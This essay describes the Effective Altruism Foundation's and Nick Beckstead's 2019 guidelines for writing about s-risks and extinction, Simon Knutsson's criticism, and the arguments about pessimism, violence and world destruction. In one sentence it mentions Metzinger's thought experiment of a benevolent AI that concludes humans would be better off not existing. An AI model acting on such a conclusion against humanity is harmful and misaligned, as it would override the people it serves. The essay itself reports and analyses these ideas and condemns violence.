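# The Effective Altruism Foundation's 2019 guidelines for writing about s-risks, and how they were received

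## Who wrote the guidelines, and why in 2019

In 2019 two sets of guidelines for writing about the far future circulated privately within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity with roots in Switzerland and Germany, wrote one for writers whose chief moral concern is suffering. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) asked them to make sure that no reader came away thinking human extinction might be worth causing. Nick Beckstead, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the other, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), for organisations whose chief concern is preventing extinction. He asked them to acknowledge that the future could go badly even if humanity survives.

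EAF regarded the two documents as cooperation that would benefit people with different values. Simon Knutsson, a philosophy PhD student at Stockholm University and a former researcher at EAF's research arm, was much more critical. In an October essay, Knutsson (2019) described a behind-the-scenes effort to influence which ideas about ethics people write about in public, around the time that Open Philanthropy gave EAF $1 million. Besides making this accusation, he is the source for most of what outsiders know about the months when the documents were private.

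### S-risks and existential risks

Both documents concern longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists had focused much of their thinking on existential risk, or x-risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of EAF complained that this definition lumps extinction together with futures full of misery, and that people often used the term as if it meant only extinction.

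A risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is called an s-risk, to distinguish it from a risk of extinction. In *S-risks*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, Daniel (2017) gave an example in which nobody intends harm. Suppose humanity survives and learns to build software with feelings. The earliest of these artificial minds cannot communicate in language, people run them in enormous numbers, and they suffer without anybody noticing. An organisation that worked only on preventing extinction would have done nothing about this suffering.

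The old definition, which Daniel used in the talk, covered outcomes in which intense suffering spreads through the cosmos, in amounts "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". A big enough future meets this definition almost however well it goes. Readers of the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund*, a post of November 2018, noticed this at once. One cited EAF's own example of an s-risk, a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones, or ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. The commenter called this "a pretty amazing outcome", not something to prevent. One of the fund's managers replied that EAF was already thinking about a definition that would be more intuitive to people with other values, and that would probably cover only the few per cent of scenarios from which most of the expected suffering comes.

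The change took another year. In the September 2019 version of their guidelines, Vollmer and colleagues still told readers to expect it by the end of 2019. Under the new definition, an s-risk is the risk of an event that would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", and an amount is significant if it is large relative to expected future suffering. EAF added that expected future suffering includes only suffering that people can do something about.

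The standard for what counts as an s-risk therefore changed from absolute to relative, which has some odd effects. If an s-risk is an event that would push suffering far above the amount expected in the future, a nearly certain catastrophe doesn't qualify, because the expected amount already includes it. A commenter on the fund post noticed this and proposed a better reading, under which an event is an s-risk if the difference between suffering with it and without it is large relative to expected future suffering. Even then, an event can stop being an s-risk merely because someone comes to think that another, worse event is more likely. For instance, Althaus and Gloor kept 10^25 unhappy beings as an example of an s-risk, but that number is tiny to someone who already expects 10^30.

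Whether every s-risk is also an x-risk depends on one's values. Daniel introduced s-risks as a kind of x-risk, but allowed an exception for a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Anyone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard that universe as humanity reaching its full potential. According to a note on the passage, EAF's researchers updated it in June 2019, after the first draft of the EAF guidelines and before both documents were shared privately.

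### Why the two camps disagree about extinction

Suffering-focused ethics (SFE) is a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Someone with such a view can agree with a conventional longtermist on every fact about the future and still judge extinction differently.

Althaus and Gloor explain this by comparing work against extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. A few of the tickets are utopias, many are mixed, and some are horrible. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on two numbers. One is the expected ratio of happiness to suffering if humanity survives, H/S. The other is what they call the normative exchange rate, n: how many units of happiness it takes, by one's own values, to make up for one unit of suffering. Reducing extinction risk is good by those values only if

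H/S > n.

Suppose two people agree that the future will hold a hundred times as much happiness as suffering. The one who sets n at 1 will think this future is very good and its loss would be an astronomical disaster, while the one who sets n at 1,000 will think it is bad on balance. For the second person, losing the future is no longer the main thing wrong with extinction, though everyone alive would still die. If no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, n is infinite and no ratio is high enough.

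People disagree about the ratio too. Some notable effective altruists had put it at a million to one in conversation, according to Althaus and Gloor, who thought that far too high given how little anyone knows. They still put the ratio above one, and plausibly quite a bit above, when counting extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equals. Vollmer and colleagues went further and wrote that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. They cited no survey for this. If this is true, the camps disagree mostly about n, i.e. about values, and more evidence about the future will do little to resolve the disagreement.

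Beckstead, from the other side, identified the same two points of division. He wanted longtermists to state their assumptions openly, including that it is very valuable for many flourishing future generations to exist and that future lives will on average be worth having. He had a stake in both, since his doctoral dissertation, as Knutsson quotes it, includes the premise that the expected value of the future is "astronomically great" if humanity may survive for millions of years or longer.

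A high n does not imply a plan to end the world. Althaus and Gloor urged people who prioritise s-risks to cooperate closely with those working to prevent extinction and to complement their efforts. Still, people working to prevent extinction might understandably want some reassurance.

### EAF's turn towards the other longtermists

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a small organisation that had recently narrowed its aims. Its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), began in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, according to the *Transparency* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In its plans for 2018, EAF described itself as a Berlin-based charity, with 11 to 16 full-time posts, that raised money for other charities, built up the German-speaking effective altruism community and did research on s-risks. During 2019 it handed over the community work and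 moved to London. In 2020 the s-risk work of both EAF and FRI continued under a new name, CLR, which became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. EAF ceased operations in 2025.

The main funders of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Beckstead was Open Philanthropy's programme officer for effective altruism. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research group at Oxford.

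The fullest account of relations between the camps before 2019 comes from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) itself. In its plans for 2020, posted on 23 December 2019, EAF wrote that the camps had collaborated little until 2018, even though their philosophical views overlapped and both worried about artificial intelligence. EAF believed that its work on s-risks got less attention than it could have as a result. It had spent four years trying to increase collaboration by visiting other research groups and asking for their comments. In response to what it heard, it decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on how to reduce s-risks, and it encouraged others who prioritised s-risks to do the same. EAF said it considered the research more pressing anyway.

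That post was also an appeal for donations, which a story about growing cooperation would help. But the comments on the 2018 fund launch support what it said about mistrust. The reader who had objected to the 10^25 example also asked whether the fund considered human extinction benign compared with such a future. The manager who replied said no, but volunteered that he held roughly that view himself and that his colleague Jonas Vollmer did not. He said this would make no difference to the grants, because the fund wanted to avoid anything "weakly positive on some plausible moral views and very negative on others". His answer was candid, and somebody who already worried about EAF could have found it either reassuring or alarming.

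The EAF guidelines put that policy into writing for a wider group. Vollmer and his co-authors argued that cooperative writing would build trust, and they expected it to lead to benefits such as joint retreats with leading AI alignment researchers and better access to large donors. They did not claim to speak for everyone with suffering-focused views, but they described EAF as the main group within effective altruism advocating for reducing suffering, and therefore well placed to set an example.

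### From the first draft to publication

Jonas Vollmer, Stefan Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus wrote the EAF guidelines on behalf of EAF and FRI. Vollmer and Torges were EAF's co-executive directors. Gloor was responsible for EAF's priorities and had helped to establish the term s-risk, and Althaus sat on the board, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Investment Policy* (2019).

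They wrote the first version in March 2019. In May, EAF held a workshop near San Francisco called "Preventing disvalue from AI", with 21 researchers from organizations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and FHI. Torges later told Knutsson that Beckstead had invited a number of people to EAF's retreat that month, so the two sides were working together by May at the latest.

Beckstead's text is dated 3 July 2019. Five organisations endorsed it: 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; CEA; the Center for Applied Rationality; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety; and Open Philanthropy itself. Four individuals also endorsed it: Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman. Neither FHI nor the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), another Oxford research group, endorsed it as an institution, though Vollmer and colleagues had listed both among the organisations it was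 meant to reach. On 26 July Torges asked Knutsson whether he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson was uncomfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic, "similar to GPI's reservations". This suggests that GPI, at least, thought it improper for a university institute to sign.

Torges sent Knutsson both documents on 18 July. EAF later said that it sent them out at the same time and that each links to the other. Both included a request to ask permission before sharing them, and Beckstead said his document "was not intended for publication". Open Philanthropy awarded its grant to EAF the same month. Knutsson objected to the guidelines, and on 29 July he proposed that FRI remove him from its website, which it did.

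EAF revised its text on 10 September. Knutsson believes the revision followed his complaints and may have softened some passages. He could not check, because he had lost access to the July version and EAF would not give it to him. He published his criticism on 16 October. In its post of 23 December, EAF announced that it was making both documents public and conceded that it should have done so sooner.

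### Who prompted whom

EAF described Beckstead's part in two ways. In the September text, Vollmer and colleagues wrote that Beckstead produced his guidelines "in response to us writing these guidelines". In December, EAF wrote that it had "worked with Nick Beckstead" to develop a set of communication guidelines. Both descriptions can be true, since EAF may well have drafted first, shown Beckstead the draft and received his own guidelines in return, with each side commenting on the other's text.

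Both documents contain a statement against violence in the name of doing good, in almost word for word the same form. Beckstead described his as mirroring a stand that EAF was taking, which suggests that the statement originated with EAF. But Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, also contributed to the EAF guidelines. A footnote there credits him with the examples of what the statement covers, such as robbing a bank at gunpoint to give the money to a noble cause.

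The footnote does not show how much Beckstead shaped the rest of the guidelines. Knutsson cares most about the passage that discourages writers from promoting the idea that the future will probably contain more bad than good. He gathered from a conversation that Beckstead had been involved in that part too, but he does not say whom he spoke with or what Beckstead did. In November 2019 he asked Torges whether Beckstead had wanted EAF to write guidelines, and whether Beckstead had edited the document or commented on it. According to Knutsson's summary of the replies (2019), Torges first said that he could not share further information, and three days later that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson also wrote to Beckstead in January 2020 and had received no answer by the end of the month.

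## What the two documents ask writers to do

Vollmer and colleagues meant their guidelines to cover all public communication, including personal blogs, social media, essays, books, talks, meetups and scholarly publications. They asked people to follow the spirit of the guidelines rather than the letter when in doubt.

Knutsson suspected that in September EAF softened a passage about citations. He thought the July version might have told readers to "strongly consider" citing certain works, where the September version has "could consider". The version EAF published in December had a new note about the decision to make the document public. The note at first misdated the decision to December 2020, and EAF corrected it after a reader of its plans for 2020 spotted the error.

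### EAF's four recommendations

Above all, EAF wanted to reduce the chance that a reader would contemplate causing extinction. Vollmer and colleagues worried about people who expect a bad future and are willing to act alone on their own calculations. They therefore asked anyone writing about suffering-focused ethics or s-risks to consider whether somebody could conclude that it might be good to cause human extinction or to disrupt efforts to prevent it. They also asked writers to consider how the idea would sound after several people had passed it on and garbled it.

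They considered a text especially risky if it presents raising extinction risk as praiseworthy, brings to mind the option of destroying the world, or suggests methods. If such ideas are the core of the text, the author should reconsider publishing it. If a reader could merely infer them, the author should look for ways to make that less likely.

This part of the guidelines linked to two existing texts, either as examples of risky writing or as examples of theory that people can already read. One was an essay by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger about a benevolent artificial intelligence that concludes humans would be better off not existing. The other was Knutsson's paper *The World Destruction Argument*, about the objection that some moral theories would require killing everyone. A journal had accepted that paper by July 2019, so the guidelines' inclusion of scholarly work mattered in practice.

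Their general advice is much broader and also covers texts that never mention extinction. They recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall", on the grounds that many articles already covered the theoretical questions. Writers could also circulate sensitive texts among researchers as Google Docs or PDFs instead of posting them publicly online. EAF said it had raised awareness of s-risks this way.

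A commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans asked whether the rule about extinction applied to arguing that people should work on priorities other than extinction risk, or to advocating voluntary human extinction. The commenter thought both should be fine if done honestly and civilly. EAF answered "sure, that seems fine" to the first, but said that advocating voluntary extinction might inspire riskier content, depending on framing and context. So it was wary even of a peaceful proposal if somebody else might turn it into a violent one.

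Vollmer and colleagues asked writers who still want to discuss the fundamental questions to do so in a balanced way, going beyond what academic norms require. They asked them to include some of the best arguments against the position and, if appropriate, to mention that many effective altruists accept those arguments. On values, Vollmer and colleagues suggested citing Beckstead's dissertation or works on moral uncertainty, which deal with how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right. On facts, they suggested essays arguing that the future may be good, including one by Shulman on whether pleasure takes as much energy to produce as pain. They left the choice of sources to the writer. For writing about present-day suffering, they thought it more cooperative and more persuasive to appeal to the fact that everyone agrees suffering is bad than to bring in suffering-focused ethics explicitly.

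Neither document asks writers to lie. A writer can cite an opposing view and note its popularity without endorsing it, and if honesty and cooperation conflict in a way the writer can't resolve, honesty should take priority. But this rule offers less protection than it might seem to, because someone who believes that the future will be bad can follow the advice to write about practical matters instead, and so leave the subject out entirely without writing anything false.

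The advice on promoting cooperation is easier to accept. Vollmer and colleagues welcomed more writing on moral trade, in which people with different values each do something that the other cares about. They also listed existing work, including Bostrom's on the "unilateralist's curse". This curse arises when many people could each take some drastic action alone, and each estimates its value with some error. The action will go ahead as soon as the most optimistic of them approves, even if it is harmful and nearly everyone else can see that. EAF also suggested acknowledging that people can improve the long-term future by preventing extinction or helping civilisation flourish, and it expected this to encourage others to write about reducing s-risks.

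Finally, EAF asked writers to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. It was concerned that graphic passages might provoke rash, emotional decisions and make particular outcomes seem more likely than they are. It advised using such passages only where they are integral to the point, and with caveats. It gave the same advice about vivid dystopias.

A checklist summarizes this advice. Before starting, writers should ask whether a more practical topic would bring most of the benefits, and whether the new text would add enough to existing writing to be worth the risk. They might also consider working with somebody who disagrees. Before publishing, they should "model your least sophisticated reader", check the text for balance, and consider asking people with different views, and Vollmer or Gloor, for comments.

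The test of the least sophisticated reader has two parts. The first is whether this reader could conclude that the future is more negative than the author thinks. That is a question about accuracy, and few writers would object to it. The second is whether this reader could conclude that increasing extinction risk might be right. This makes authors responsible for an inference they may reject, drawn by the person least able to follow the argument. Somebody could draw that inference from almost any public essay on whether happiness can make up for suffering. A writer therefore has to judge how likely this is and weigh it against the benefits, and EAF set no threshold.

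### Beckstead's recommendations

Beckstead asked writers on extinction risk to make a point of mentioning things that matter to suffering-focused readers, even if they matter less to the writers. The main one is that humanity might survive but have a future much worse than it could have been, perhaps with great suffering. He said this could result from the legacy of flawed cultures, some failures to align AI with human intentions, conflict between advanced AI systems, or a single world power with bad principles. Writers could also mention ways to improve the future besides preventing extinction, such as preventing AI arms races or building a more inclusive and reflective culture. They should avoid implying that longtermism is only about extinction, or that survival guarantees a near-perfect future, unless they were deliberately arguing for those views.

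If they also state their assumptions about the value of future lives, as he wanted, a reader who rejects one of those assumptions can see where to stop accepting the argument.

One recommendation, in bold because it was especially important to EAF, is to highlight ideas for reducing astronomical harms where appropriate, such as AI alignment research aimed specifically at avoiding the worst outcomes. Beckstead recommended this only if the writer finds it comfortable and plausibly helpful, the audience might be receptive (for example, advanced readers who are open to unusual ideas), and the writer follows EAF's guidelines. The recommendation EAF wanted most is therefore the easiest to decline, since anyone who finds it uncomfortable is excused. The last condition also applies EAF's guidelines to members of the other camp when they write about reducing these harms.

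The rest of Beckstead's list is closer to EAF's. He asked writers to mention ideas that discourage extremism, including moral uncertainty, moral trade and the unilateralist's curse, because discussing world-historical stakes in consequentialist terms can lead to harm. He also asked them to learn about suffering-focused views and passed on four readings that EAF recommended. Anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism should consider asking for comments from someone who knows the s-risk perspective, such as Vollmer or Gloor. These two therefore offered to review texts from both camps.

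Beckstead wanted writers to put promoting the truth ahead of cooperation when they couldn't reconcile the two. He listed four results he would consider counterproductive: treating ideas as more plausible than one thinks they are, giving attention to hypotheses too implausible to discuss, citing work that doesn't deserve it on its merits, and supporting proposals one finds unpromising. Promoting the truth is a broader aim than honesty, since a writer who keeps quiet about an important belief is still honest but does little to promote the truth. As the documents were written, an extinction-focused writer therefore had a stronger excuse than a suffering-focused writer for ignoring an awkward recommendation.

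### The shared stand against violence

The two documents share a statement in which Beckstead and EAF start from actions that almost everyone regards as harmful, wrong or dishonourable, including certain forms of deception, promise-breaking, manipulation, harassment and violence. They call the principles that forbid such actions "common sense ethics", and admit that they don't know exactly what makes the actions wrong. They leave hard cases open, such as a soldier who volunteers to kill enemy combatants in a plainly unjust war, but refuse to tolerate "straightforward and severe violations of common sense ethics that involve violence".

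Each word in that phrase narrows the ban. Robbing a bank at gunpoint for charity is a clear violation because it is violent, severe and illegal, and nearly everyone considers it wrong. A charity director who lies to donors to help the organisation falls outside the ban because lying isn't violent. In a borderline case, an activist breaks into a factory farm to rescue hens and severely injures a guard in self-defence after he attacks her. Beckstead left this case outside the ban because self-defence makes it unclear whether people would widely condemn her. His rough test for whether a violent act violates common sense ethics was whether he would expect it to be illegal. He added that many of the acts outside the ban are still wrong.

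Both texts call it highly dubious that violence could lead to the best results, but they declare violence unacceptable whatever the merits of that claim. The ban therefore does not depend on proving the claim false. This matters for consequentialist readers, who might otherwise look for an exception.

Both texts say that people who commit or advocate such acts are not welcome in the community, and strongly encourage readers to report them. EAF named Vollmer as the contact, and Beckstead named Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy and Julia Wise of CEA. They also wanted to hear about anyone "seriously considering or seriously discussing" such acts. This would not be grounds for removal, but they wanted to know early in case the matter developed further. Vollmer and colleagues added that they were not aware of any cases, that they would investigate reports, and that they would respect the confidentiality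 of reasonable people who came to them. They acknowledged a delicate balance with open discourse. The clarifying examples help only partly with this, because they are all about acts and don't show where an academic argument about killing becomes serious discussion of it.

### Two invented essays

An example makes the practical difference easier to see. Suppose a suffering-focused writer has drafted an essay called "The Future Will Probably Be Bad". She opens with a page on what a digital mind might feel while its owner tortures it. She then argues that there will be many such minds, that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for their pain, and that people should stop assuming extinction would be a tragedy.

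Under EAF's guidelines, she would first consider writing something else, perhaps an article on legal protection for digital minds that takes no position on the future as a whole. If she wants to keep her thesis, she could send the essay to a few researchers as a PDF. To publish it, she would shorten the torture scene, say how likely she thinks it is, and drop or rework the remark about extinction. She would also add the best case that happiness can outweigh suffering, cite Beckstead's dissertation, and note that many effective altruists hold this view. Finally, she would discuss moral uncertainty and compromise. She could keep the thesis if she believes it, but the essay would also give readers reasons to doubt it.

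Another writer claims in a draft essay on engineered pandemics that if humanity avoids extinction this century, its descendants will flourish for millions of years. Under Beckstead's guidelines, he would change "will" to "could" and add that the survivors might instead build a civilisation full of suffering. He would say that his argument assumes it is very good for future generations to exist and that their lives will be worth living on average. He might also mention moral uncertainty. If he expects a receptive audience and is comfortable with the subject, he might include a paragraph on designing AI to avoid the worst outcomes. He need not change his conclusion that preventing such pandemics is urgent, or present the best arguments against it.

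### Whether the exchange was even

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans made a similar objection, calling the trade "a bit asymmetric". The commenter argued that people in both camps would regard s-risks as astronomically bad, so conventional longtermists gave up little by mentioning them. Suffering-focused writers had to emphasise moral uncertainty, cite arguments against their own values and soften the framing of their arguments against the other side, in exchange for those mentions and grant money. The commenter asked whether Beckstead's guidelines included any specific suffering-focused views, such as negative utilitarianism (only reducing suffering matters) or the procreation asymmetry (there is a reason not to create miserable people but no similar reason to create happy ones).

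The commenter had to ask because the texts were still private when the discussion began. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020*, a later copy of the same post, still says that EAF is waiting to hear whether the people and organisations supporting Beckstead's guidelines want to publish them.

EAF replied that both sets of guidelines ask for moral uncertainty and for arguments that matter to the other camp, while letting writers represent their own views honestly. It argued that balanced arguments would also persuade more effective altruists, and said its recent workshops and drafts had received far more engagement than its earlier advocacy of suffering-focused ethics, though it was less sure that this would hold outside the movement. EAF said that feedback on the guidelines had been largely positive, and that it would reassess them at the end of the year and could discontinue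 them in the worst case. It also told the commenter that both texts were now public.

The reply did not settle whether Beckstead had included the views the commenter listed. Beckstead named none of them. He linked to EAF's case for suffering-focused ethics and put an essay by Gloor on such value systems in his reading list, but those readings are for the writer's own education. EAF's reading list, by contrast, consists mostly of works for suffering-focused writers to cite to their readers. As EAF said, the two documents are similar on moral uncertainty, although Beckstead recommended it as a safeguard against extremism and EAF as a counterweight to a writer's own moral views.

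After the reply, the commenter still saw a difference in how each side dealt with the other's concerns, but conceded that the exchange "might be fair anyway". Astronomical suffering might not be a practical concern for someone who expects far more well-being to outweigh it, so a request to discuss it does ask something of that person. The two people in the earlier example both expect a hundred times as much happiness as suffering, say 100 units to 1. For the one who weighs them equally, preventing all the suffering would raise the future's value only from 99 to 100, while extinction would lose all 99. For the one whose exchange rate is 1,000, preventing the suffering would raise the value from −900 to +100. The first person has no objection to preventing s-risks but little reason to write a page about them.

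So conventional longtermists did make a concession, but only of attention, while suffering-focused writers conceded some of the argument about values itself. EAF's management knew this when it accepted the arrangement. Torges sent Knutsson both documents with a message that, as Knutsson quotes it, said EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He expected the discussion to improve anyway, because more widely read texts would take EAF's perspective into account. He said that EAF had already been able to comment on key content by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

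That trade-off could be worthwhile for someone who mainly wants other people to work on reducing s-risks, since a few sentences in a popular book may reach more readers than an essay on a suffering-focused blog. It could be a bad one for someone who wants to persuade people that suffering matters more than happiness. The commenter on EAF's plans also saw this, and suggested that two organisations might be best, one to work on s-risks while emphasising moral uncertainty and another to argue openly for suffering-focused ethics.

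## The argument that pessimistic writing can cause harm

EAF asked suffering-focused writers to hold back because of a prediction about their readers. Vollmer and colleagues named three beliefs that they considered dangerous in combination, and abbreviated them as NNT:

- **Negative future:** on its current course, civilisation will probably produce more disvalue than value.
- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism:** people should always maximise expected value by their own lights, even against common-sense rules and the views of nearly everyone else.
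- **Taking ideas seriously:** people should act on what they explicitly believe and aim for, even if that leads them to inventive or unusual plans.

Someone who believes only that the future is bad may just be gloomy. Vollmer and colleagues thought the risk of harm was much greater if she also believes that she may act alone to change it and that she should follow this reasoning wherever it goes. They didn't claim that everyone with all three beliefs would do harm, since that also depends on what else a person believes.

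Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who hold all three beliefs are much likelier than others to do serious harm, for example by sabotaging efforts to prevent extinction.
2. Writing about s-risks can lead readers to believe in a negative future, whether or not the author wants that.
3. Some of those readers will be naive unilateralists who take ideas seriously, despite EAF's best efforts.
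4. So writers should do less to promote the belief in a negative future, and should discourage naive unilateralism.

EAF did not want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, because it regarded this as a core idea of effective altruism. The movement depends on people who hear an unusual argument, such as one about how much good their money could do, and change their lives because of it. EAF depended on such people more than most organizations did, since few others would devote a career to preventing suffering in software that doesn't exist yet.

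### Which belief to discourage

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose 10,000 people read an essay on s-risks. Of these, 5% believe in a negative future, 2% are naive unilateralists and 20% take ideas seriously, and the three beliefs are independent of each other. The number of readers who hold all three is

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 2.

Halving any of the three shares would reduce this to one, so the multiplication gives no reason to concentrate on pessimism. EAF's reason was that it was already discouraging naive unilateralism and that, of the three, pessimism was the one that its own work might spread. That is a good reason to feel responsible for pessimism, but it doesn't show that pessimism is the easiest of the three to reduce.

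The beliefs probably aren't independent either. People who finish a long essay on astronomical suffering are presumably more inclined than most to take ideas seriously. If 60% of them take ideas seriously, the number of dangerous readers rises from two to six. To judge a particular essay, one would also want to know how many of the readers who already hold the other two beliefs (40 people, with the original numbers) it converts to pessimism. EAF did not estimate this.

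The belief in a negative future is also partly a value judgement. Someone whose exchange rate is 1,000, as in the earlier example, can hold this belief without being gloomy about the facts. Asking her not to promote it means asking her to say less about her ethics. Vollmer and colleagues said in a footnote that they took no position on whether moral advocacy in general is uncooperative, and that their main concern was harmful action by people with all three beliefs.

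### Evidence of violence

EAF had no example of the harm it feared. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that they were "not aware of specific instances of wrongful aggression". They called the danger real but put no probability on it. A small chance of an enormous harm can justify a precaution that takes little effort. But giving up a thesis is a considerable sacrifice for a philosopher, so it matters how small the chance is.

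The closest thing to an example came six years later, on 17 May 2025, when a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Federal authorities attributed the attack to his "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Anti-natalists think it is wrong to have children, and pro-mortalists think it is best for sentient beings to die soon. A website that appeared to be connected to the bombing also cited negative utilitarianism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fringe theories, a friend's death and massive explosives* (2025). Suffering-focused writers discuss that theory too, so the case gives some support to the premise that someone can kill in the name of a pessimistic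 philosophy.

The bombing gives much less support to the idea that s-risk writing leads to violence. The bomber chose a clinic as a symbol of reproduction, and he neither tried to cause extinction nor interfered with work to prevent it. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) identified his ideology as efilism (from "life" spelled backwards), whose adherents think it desirable to exterminate all conscious beings. Efilists gather mostly around a few online influencers, several of whom had justified or advocated violence, whereas EAF condemned it. The bomber's motives also seem to have been partly personal. In an audio file on the website, the speaker said he was angry that he had been brought into existence without his consent, and the website's author mentioned the recent death of a close friend. Brian Levin, an expert on extremism, told the Los Angeles Times that the antinatalist movement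 to which the author linked condemns violence, and described a young man in suicidal despair. None of these accounts mentions s-risks.

Efilism had existed since the late 2000s, and Pozzoli wrote that nobody had previously linked it to ideological violence. It is far more extreme than anything in EAF's guidelines, yet it circulated for about fifteen years before an attack like this one. This suggests the risk from milder writing is low, though not zero.

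The bomber said he wanted to get people's attention, and he complained at length that social media platforms were censoring efilist content. EAF's remedy of discouraging public discussion could therefore make some people with such views angrier, if they come to think that others are silencing them. But this is only one man's grievance, and a platform's ban is much harsher than a request to write about something else.

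The case also makes EAF's wariness about advocating voluntary extinction easier to understand. The commenter who asked about this had noted that even arguing for other priorities could contribute to extinction, if it persuaded people to do less to prevent it. That didn't worry EAF, presumably because someone can prefer another cause without believing that the future is bad. But an essay in favour of voluntary extinction gives readers a reason to want humanity gone, and a naive unilateralist may ignore the word "voluntary". EAF didn't give this explanation itself. It said it lacked the capacity for a detailed public reply, and offered to share its thoughts if the commenter wanted to write about these topics.

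### EAF's three grounds for restraint

EAF's first argument was that people who hold all three beliefs might harm others by those people's own standards. Most effective altruists want the future to be as good as possible, and somebody who expects it to be bad might obstruct their work. Vollmer and colleagues therefore considered it uncooperative to promote the three beliefs together, or even some of them. They thought readers should care about this even if they don't share the other side's values, and cited common sense, Kant and the philosopher Derek Parfit. They also appealed to multiverse-wide superrationality, the idea that a large enough universe may contain many agents who reason as you do. Your decision to cooperate would then be evidence that they will cooperate too, which may benefit your values elsewhere.

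Taken literally, this reasoning rules out too much. If promoting any part of the combination is uncooperative, then so is encouraging people to take ideas seriously, which EAF was happy to do.

The second reason was that violence would damage EAF's own cause. Vollmer and colleagues thought an attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. They also expected violence to lead others to shut suffering-focused people out of AI alignment work, and to drive away donors and recruits. They wrote that any future work would be impossible if the group became despised. They therefore thought many of their recommendations were worth following even if the other camp did nothing in return.

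The guidelines didn't explain why extinction would backfire. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, gave several possible reasons. If only humans died, there would be more room for suffering wild animals, and no humans left who might one day help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again and perhaps produce another civilisation that spreads through space. An advanced AI that killed everyone might go on to create far more sentient beings than it had destroyed. Knutsson also gave opposing reasons, chiefly that extinct humans can't spread suffering beyond Earth, and he left the question open. Still, his paper, which EAF linked to in its advice on risky content, makes a fuller case against acting on pessimism than the guidelines do.

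The third reason was that both camps would gain from cooperation. EAF hoped for joint retreats, access to large donors, talented recruits and advice from senior researchers. Some of this happened. The 21 researchers at its May 2019 workshop rated the content 4.3 out of 5 on average, and estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In December EAF cited 80,000 Hours' job board as an example of popular material that represented s-risks better.

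The timing makes it hard to credit the guidelines with all of these gains. The workshop took place after the first draft but two months before Torges sent Knutsson the documents, and by then EAF had given 80,000 Hours and Ord its comments. The gains may have come from the negotiations with Beckstead, or from the four years EAF had spent building better relations. Torges didn't mention what EAF had suggested to 80,000 Hours and Ord, or whether they had accepted it, in his covering message as Knutsson (2019) quotes it in the October essay.

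The gains also went mostly to EAF and its research, while much of the burden fell on individual writers. A philosopher at a university doesn't necessarily benefit when EAF has a better relationship with DeepMind. She might agree that the deal was good for reducing s-risks and still wonder why she should change her paper.

### The World Destruction Argument

The argument in the title of Knutsson's paper is an old objection to negative utilitarianism. If only minimising suffering matters, it seems that anyone who could kill everyone painlessly ought to do so. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection against his own theory in 1955, R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958, and Ord endorsed it in 2013. Knutsson argued that people who make this objection often hold theories just as vulnerable to it.

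Knutsson's main example is traditional utilitarianism, which says that an act is right if no other available act would lead to a greater sum of happiness minus suffering. In a case he calls "Suboptimal Earth", someone could increase this sum by killing everyone on Earth and replacing them with new beings, such as sentient machines. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described a similar objection in 1984, in which the replacements are exactly as happy as the people they replace.

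Invented numbers make the comparison clear. Assume that the killing is painless and that there are only three options:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Everyone dies and nobody replaces them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies and new beings replace them | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Neither a negative utilitarian nor a traditional utilitarian can choose the option in which humanity lives. The negative utilitarian has to choose the empty world, because it contains no suffering, while the traditional utilitarian has to choose replacement, which the negative utilitarian considers the worst of the three.

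A traditional utilitarian might reply that negative utilitarianism recommends killing everyone in more situations, including a paradise where somebody will one day have a mild headache. Knutsson answered that it's unclear what "more" means unless one specifies how to count possible situations. He also described a similar case against traditional utilitarianism, in which someone destroys a paradise with no suffering to make room for slightly happier beings.

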